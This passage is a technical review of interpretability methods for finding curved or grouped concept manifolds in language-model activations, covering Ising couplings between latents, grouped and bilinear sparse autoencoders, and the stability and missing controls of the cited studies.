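The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between latents i and j, controlling for all the others. If latents for "beach" and "sunburn" fire together only because both fire with a latent for "summer", the coupling between them is zero.

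With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln(P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only the first) × P(only the second)))

Suppose two latents each fire on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they fire together on 1% of tokens and J is 0. If they fire together on 5%, J is 0.71. If they fire together on only 0.1%, J is −0.63.

The third step divides the latents into communities, which are groups whose members are strongly coupled to each other and weakly coupled to other latents. This step ignores the signs of the couplings because a latent that is reliably inactive when another is active is as informative as one that is active alongside it. As a check, the researchers look for groups whose codes vary mainly along a few directions.

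The signs of the couplings within a group indicate how its latents represent the manifold. Mostly positive couplings suggest capture, in which the latents fire together across the whole manifold. Mostly negative couplings suggest tiling, in which different latents fire on different parts of it. A mixture suggests dilution. Capture also requires the group to be small.

The four-latent circle does not fit this classification neatly. Neighbouring latents often fire together, but opposite ones never do. If the four neighbouring pairs have positive couplings and the two opposite pairs have negative ones, the average sign is only 0.33. The group could therefore look like dilution, even though it is the most compact perfect solution with two latents per dimension.

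Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents on colours, days and temperature. For each manifold, they took the three latents that best explained it and checked whether each measure grouped them together. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. The cosine similarity of the atoms and the correlation between activation sizes did not separate them.

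The circle shows why grouping atoms by similarity can fail. With four latents, neighbouring atoms are perpendicular and opposite ones have a cosine similarity of −1, so none look related. Each atom is much closer to its neighbours when there are 24 latents, and linking similar atoms would recover the whole group. This helps to explain how Engels and colleagues found circles with a method that failed in this comparison.

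The comparison involves only nine latents, and only nine pairs of them belong to the same manifold. The simpler conditional probability did about as well as the Ising couplings, so the test gives little reason to prefer the couplings.

The full procedure, applied to all the latents of a BatchTopK autoencoder, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping "possible but unreliable". Latents that respond to several things blur the pattern of joint firing, and in theory dilution, the case they find in real models, does not produce well-defined communities. The method therefore works best in the two cases where it is least needed. Goodfire also does not consider grouping latents after training the most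 efficient approach, and is developing architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

### Building the groups in

Replacing directions with prototypes, as SpaDE does, would not solve the problem when several manifolds are added together. Bhalla and colleagues show that prototypes cover the combined surface instead of the separate manifolds. If an activation adds a vector for one of seven days to a vector for one of ten colours, there are 70 combinations to cover. Each prototype represents one day together with one colour, so no subset of the prototypes represents the days alone.

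Composite quadratic latents form groups during training, because the sparse mixing matrix determines which squared projections to combine, so nobody has to search for related latents afterwards.

A single composite latent cannot capture a circle, contrary to the claim by Dooms and colleagues, because capture requires an accurate reconstruction of every point. On a circle centred on the origin, the latent x₁² + x₂² is constant, so it contributes the same matrix to the reconstruction at every point, while the table of products changes. It accounts for at most half of the table's squared size. The latents x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂ can account for the rest, but each of the three latents has the same value at opposite points, so on a centred circle of twelve months they would not distinguish January from July.

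The groups are not unique either. When Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, but the space they covered together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

Dalili and Mahdavi keep linear projections but select them in groups. Their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) computes several coordinates for each group and keeps the few groups with the longest coordinate vectors. It leaves all the coordinates in a selected group unchanged, including negative ones. On a circle of radius 1, a group with the coordinates cos θ and sin θ has length 1 at every angle, so the same group can be active for every point on the circle, and its two coordinates give the point's position. A penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

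### The cost of too few active latents

Dalili and Mahdavi support the design with an argument about feature splitting, in which several latents divide one concept. Suppose a concept fills part of a d-dimensional subspace, its activation vectors have length t, and the autoencoder may use only k atoms at a time to represent it. If k is smaller than d, the number of atoms needed to keep every error below ε is at least proportional to

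(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1. If the atom's weight can be positive or negative, 16 evenly spaced atoms keep the error below 10% of the radius, and 158 keep it below 1%. For a six-dimensional concept with one active atom, the exponent is 5, so reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100,000. The bound grows exponentially with the concept's dimension, d. Once the number of active atoms, k, reaches d, the number of atoms needed no longer depends on the accuracy, and d atoms are enough.

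One test of the transition used artificial data with 256 concepts, each with up to 16 dimensions and four present at a time. When a TopK autoencoder could use 64 latents per vector, it represented a 16-dimensional concept with about 32 atoms. When it could use only 32 latents, the number of atoms rose to about 647, and the variance explained within the concept's subspace fell from 93% to 47%. Four-dimensional concepts used about eight atoms in both cases.

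So when TopK was allowed enough active latents, it used close to two atoms per dimension, as the ReLU autoencoders of Michaud and colleagues did on manifolds with varying strength. The exponential bound is therefore unlikely to explain dilution in Llama, where the autoencoders had at least 64 active latents and a circle needs only two at a time. The bound could still matter for concepts with many dimensions, or for tokens with so many concepts that each gets few latents.

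### Results for grouped latents

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary types of autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same text, dictionary size and number of active coordinates for all four. SASA had 4,096 groups of six coordinates, with 20 groups active per token.

| Measure | SASA | Best of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
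| Absorption of first-letter latents (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families are sets such as weekdays, countries and animals. The absorption scores measure how much other latents take over when the main latents for a letter or family respond too weakly.

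SASA's lower absorption of families is partly due to judging a six-coordinate group as one unit, while an ordinary latent has a single coordinate. Narrowing the groups to two coordinates raised absorption to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary autoencoder. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores individual coordinates for every model. SASA did better on that test at the main setting, but not at every dictionary size and sparsity. With half as many active coordinates, for instance, BatchTopK had slightly lower absorption.

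The test of family members has a more serious bias. It gave each method up to six coordinates, but a latent or group qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that fires only on Monday would usually fail this requirement, so the test excluded the latents that a tiled dictionary would use to tell the days apart. The test shows that a single SASA group contains more information about the members than a few latents that are active across much of the family, but it doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders lack this information.

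For layer 8 of Mistral-7B, first-letter absorption was 25.9% with SASA and 66.1% with a published ReLU autoencoder. The ReLU autoencoder had twice as many atoms, twice as much training text and a different level of sparsity, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference. Within one SASA group, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

Dalili and Mahdavi then edited Mistral's activation vectors. In prompts that called for a month, removing the part of the vector in the month group's subspace reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the month group raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while vectors from the weekday group and random vectors had little effect. The results for weekdays were similar. These edits show that the group affects whether the model names a month, but they do not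 test whether moving around the ring changes which month it names.

A SASA group also does not always correspond to one manifold. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. This may be one reason why written explanations were less accurate for SASA. The penalty on unused dimensions only partly adapts a group to its concept. In a test on artificial data, it reduced the effective dimension of groups for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution assigns a concept to a single group, but their proof assumes that the concept occurs alone and is spread evenly over a sphere. It is not yet known whether training finds such groups when many concepts overlap.

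## How common each shape is, and how much of it the method imposes

The shape counts in both papers on bilinear autoencoders are small and were made by eye. Dooms and Gauderis judged that most of their roughly 50 candidates represented concepts linearly, but that about half showed additional nonlinear structure. Both can be true because a plot can have one dominant arm with a curve or a few clusters around it.

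The second figure describes only the candidates, which came from a search that deliberately favoured groups of related latents, so it doesn't show that half of a model's concepts are nonlinear. If only 10% of all latents had nonlinear structure, but the search was nine times as likely to select one of these as any other latent, half of the candidates would still have it. The real factor is unknown because there was no comparison group of 50 randomly chosen latents.

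Dooms and colleagues chose examples less selectively for the 2026 paper. They plotted six latents in index order, leaving out two dense ones, and described two of the six as primarily linear and four as more cluster-based. They call this sample representative, and index order should be about as good as a random draw because nothing in the training sorts the latents. But four out of six is consistent with a true share of cluster-based latents anywhere from 22% to 96%.

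Neither paper describes any of its unselected latents as curved, but there are only ten of them, four from 2025 and six from 2026. If a quarter of all latents were curved, a random sample of ten would still include no curved ones about 6% of the time.

The counts also differ on clusters, which were the majority in 2026 but not in 2025. They used different language models, mixing matrices and rules for choosing which tokens to plot. The 2026 viewer's selection is strongly weighted towards tokens with high activations. This can open gaps in a continuous arm, so some of the extra clusters may be artefacts of the plotting.

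The number of latents can also differ from the number of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" latent can be active in place of separate "blue" and "square" latents. To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 latents. It accounted for 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its 2,304 latents for each. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The share of latents with a given shape could therefore change with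 the size of the dictionary, even for the same language model.

### How many dimensions a latent uses

The eigenvalues of a quadratic latent can be computed from its weights, so researchers can measure how many dimensions it uses without judging a plot. Dooms and colleagues did this for every latent in autoencoders trained on layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Five dimensions described most composite latents well. Without a limit on the mixing matrix, most latents used nearly all 1,024 dimensions.

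They conclude that much of the structure in the model is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated geometry, and that low-dimensional latents emerge only when the autoencoder requires them. The second conclusion weakens the first, because one setting determines whether the latents from the same language model have low or nearly full rank.

A small example shows why. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents, x₁² and x₂². We could replace them with

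(x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2

For the input (0.6, 0.8), the original activations are 0.36 and 0.64, and the new ones are 0.71 and −0.20. Both pairs rebuild the same table of products, but each new latent depends on two directions instead of one. With thousands of latents, the same kind of replacement can make every latent depend on the whole space without changing the reconstruction error. The density penalty may be lower for one set of latents than for another, but it evidently does not keep the rank low.

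The choice between such sets also affects which shape we see. If the tokens form a ring in the plane of x₁ and x₂, the latent x₁² has only one meaningful axis, x₁, so the ring looks like a line segment when plotted along it. The latent x₁² + x₂² has two meaningful axes, x₁ and x₂, so its plot shows the ring.

The limit on the mixing matrix explains only part of the low rank. A composite latent with 16 base latents can have up to 32 non-zero eigenvalues. If these were all the same size, five would account for only 16% of the total. Training must therefore concentrate the latents further, by giving many of them fewer base latents or weighting the base latents unequally. An autoencoder trained on data without any concepts might do the same, so we need a baseline for these spectra before we can learn much from them about the language model.

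Low rank does not identify a shape, because a sphere, three clusters on perpendicular axes, and three unrelated concepts that share a latent all need three dimensions.

### Better reconstruction from more flexible latents

Dooms and colleagues also compared reconstruction errors on the even-numbered layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The unconstrained quadratic version consistently had the lowest error, followed by the composite version and then the atomic one. The results were similar on selected layers of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. Errors were much higher on Llama, whose activation vectors have 2,048 entries. Llama's table of products is four times as large as Qwen's, but the number of latents was the same.

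Greater flexibility alone could explain the order of the errors, which the researchers interpret as evidence that concepts occupy many more directions than their intrinsic dimension requires. An atomic latent is a special case of a composite latent, which is a special case of a quadratic one, and a more flexible autoencoder should have a lower error on almost any data. Without a density penalty, the unconstrained version is essentially principal component analysis applied to the table of products, so no other set of matrices of the same size can have a lower error, whether or not the data contain curves.

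Composite latents also have an advantage that does not depend on the shape of the data. In the published code, a full table in a plane takes four atomic latents but only three composite ones, because one composite latent can fill both of the matching entries for x₁x₂. The paper does not specify whether the atomic version had 8,192 latents, like the composite version, or 16,384, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

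A comparison in the 2025 paper is more informative because the more flexible autoencoder had fewer latents. Dooms and Gauderis found that 2,048 mixtures reconstructed the table better than 16,384 separate base latents at every layer except the first few. We would expect the opposite on a bell-shaped cloud, because the separate latents could cover every product of 128 directions (128² = 16,384), while the mixtures could cover every product of only about 63. The result therefore suggests that products of coordinates are related in ways that such a cloud would not produce, but it is not conclusive because the mixing matrix doubled the number of trainable weights and the training was short.

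Even real structure of this kind need not be curved. Leaving aside the density penalty, a bilinear autoencoder's reconstruction error depends only on the averages of products of four coordinates. Five tight clusters at the corners of a regular pentagon have exactly the same averages as points spread evenly around the circle through those corners, so the error is the same for both.

### The comparison with TopK

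Both papers also compare bilinear autoencoders with an ordinary TopK autoencoder, which had 50 active latents per token in 2025 and 32 in 2026. The TopK autoencoder rebuilds x rather than the table of products, so its error s must be converted to 2s − s²/2, as described earlier, which roughly doubles small errors. That formula assumes that the reconstruction has length 1, like the input. TopK reconstructions may be somewhat shorter, but this makes little difference. If the reconstruction has the best possible length for its direction, the converted error is 2s − s², which for s = 0.20 gives 0.36 rather than 0.38. After the conversion, bilinear autoencoders had lower errors than TopK in most of the layers and variants tested.

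The comparison still favours the bilinear autoencoders, because they use many more latents per token. Their average density in the 2025 paper is equivalent to each latent being active on about 4% of tokens, or about 650 of the 16,384 latents per token, compared with 50 for TopK. The bilinear autoencoders also learned to rebuild the table on which the researchers scored both methods, while TopK learned to rebuild the vector itself, including its sign.

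The language model may also matter. Dooms and Gauderis report errors about 20% higher on the older models GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They note that Qwen3 has layers that multiply two projections together, much as bilinear latents do. Quadratic latents may therefore suit Qwen3 better than they suit language models in general.

### What a short training run can settle

Most of the bilinear autoencoders were trained on 8 to 17 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data ordinary autoencoders need by comparing runs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference run on 500 million. It measures reconstruction by how well the language model predicts the next token from the rebuilt vectors. The run on 5 million tokens was modestly worse than the reference, and the runs on 25 and 50 million were very close to it.

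The latents took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the reference run, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents were recovered after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

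If bilinear autoencoders behave the same way, the errors reported in the two papers are more trustworthy than the individual plots. Many latents in the 2026 viewer could still change with further training, since that autoencoder trained on only 64 million tokens.

### Stable spaces and unstable latents

If different runs produce different latents, a shape from one run may not appear in the next. Dooms and Gauderis measured the overall agreement between two autoencoders with

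similarity = 2⟨A, A′⟩ / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

Here A and A′ are the two autoencoders' maps from the table of products to its reconstruction, and ⟨A, A′⟩ is their overlap. The similarity is 100% if the maps are identical. It exceeded 99% for basic autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. It was 98% for autoencoders with comparable sparsity, but much lower between the densest and the sparsest.

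We would expect high overall agreement from a method so close to principal component analysis, which gives the same answer every time. But individual latents can still differ a lot when overall agreement is high. For example, the pair x₁² and x₂² has a similarity of 1 with the pair of sums and differences that could replace it, although no latent in one pair equals a latent in the other.

Both papers compare individual latents by finding the best one-to-one pairing between two autoencoders. Dooms and Gauderis found similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties. The maximum is below 1 because latents within an autoencoder overlap, and an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8. The 2026 paper found lower similarities, 15 to 50%, and composite latents varied the most.

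The 2026 formula behind the overall agreement of more than 90% appears to contain an error. As printed, it compares two autoencoders using K, the table of overlaps between each autoencoder's own latents. Suppose one autoencoder has the latents x₁² and x₂² and another has x₃² and x₄². The two latents in each autoencoder don't overlap, so the tables are identical and the formula gives 1, although the two autoencoders have nothing in common. The 2025 formula gives 0. The error is probably only in the notation, since the 2026 paper describes the result as agreement between the spaces that the latents cover.

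Ordinary autoencoders have similar problems. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They used the same matching rule as Ghosh and colleagues. On average, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The first two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single run misses some meaningful latents.

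Leask and colleagues found a much higher figure: in GPT-2 autoencoders of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Their rule was looser, because it compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same one. But Paulo and Belrose found that requiring one-to-one matches makes little difference, and suggest that the type and size of autoencoder explain the gap instead. Leask and colleagues used ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the activations, a type that Paulo and Belrose also found more stable than TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

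These percentages are hard to compare with those for bilinear latents. The similarity of two basic bilinear latents is the cosine similarity of their l vectors multiplied by that of their r vectors, so if both are 0.7, the result is 0.49. A bilinear score of 0.5 can therefore correspond to vectors that would just meet the threshold for ordinary latents. The per-latent figures for bilinear autoencoders also come from changing the penalty, so they measure something different. Neither paper gives per-latent agreement between runs that differ only in their seed.

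Ordinary autoencoders, like quadratic ones, can learn stable spaces but unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and fall within reproducible subspaces of few dimensions. Curved concepts could be one cause. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some concepts are nonlinear, different runs may divide them into directions in different ways. But a quadratic autoencoder has much the same freedom when two unrelated concepts lie in the same plane, so instability alone is not evidence of a curve.

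### Tests that are still missing

Dooms and Gauderis could check the 2025 count most directly by building another 50 candidates, each from ten random base latents instead of ten closely connected ones. They could then plot these by the same rules and count how many show nonlinear structure. If about half did, as in the original count, the structure would have little to do with the connections between latents.

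Several raters would need to sort the plots into agreed categories without knowing which plots are controls. Their rate of agreement would show whether the categories are clear enough to use for counting. They may not be, since Dooms and Gauderis describe the same plot of conjunctions as clustered in one passage and linear in another. The concept labels also need checking, because the language model Claude wrote the 2026 viewer's short labels for its 20 most important latents in a single pass, and nobody evaluated them.

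The obvious control for reconstruction is artificial data with the same average and correlations as real activation vectors but no other structure. The three kinds of latent would probably have different errors on this data too, so only the extra improvement on real activations would be evidence of structure in the language model. The 2025 paper includes the lowest possible error on random inputs as a baseline. Autoencoders with up to 65,536 latents beat it, but it is easy to beat because real activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others.

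None of these controls would show that the language model uses the shapes. To test that, researchers would have to run the causal experiments that both papers leave to future work, and compare each edit in a latent's subspace with the same edit in a random subspace of equal size. Dooms and colleagues hope that a latent's weights will help keep such edits on the manifold.

The models in these studies are also small. The largest have about a billion parameters, and the published plots come from one layer of two even smaller models. Larger models will need much larger autoencoders. An activation vector with 4,096 entries, the size in Llama 3 8B, has about 8.4 million distinct products, 16 times as many as in the Qwen models. Keeping the same ratio of latents to products would take about 131,000 composite latents. The number of multiplications needed to compute the reconstruction error grows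 with the square of the number of latents, so that part of training would take about 256 times as many per token.
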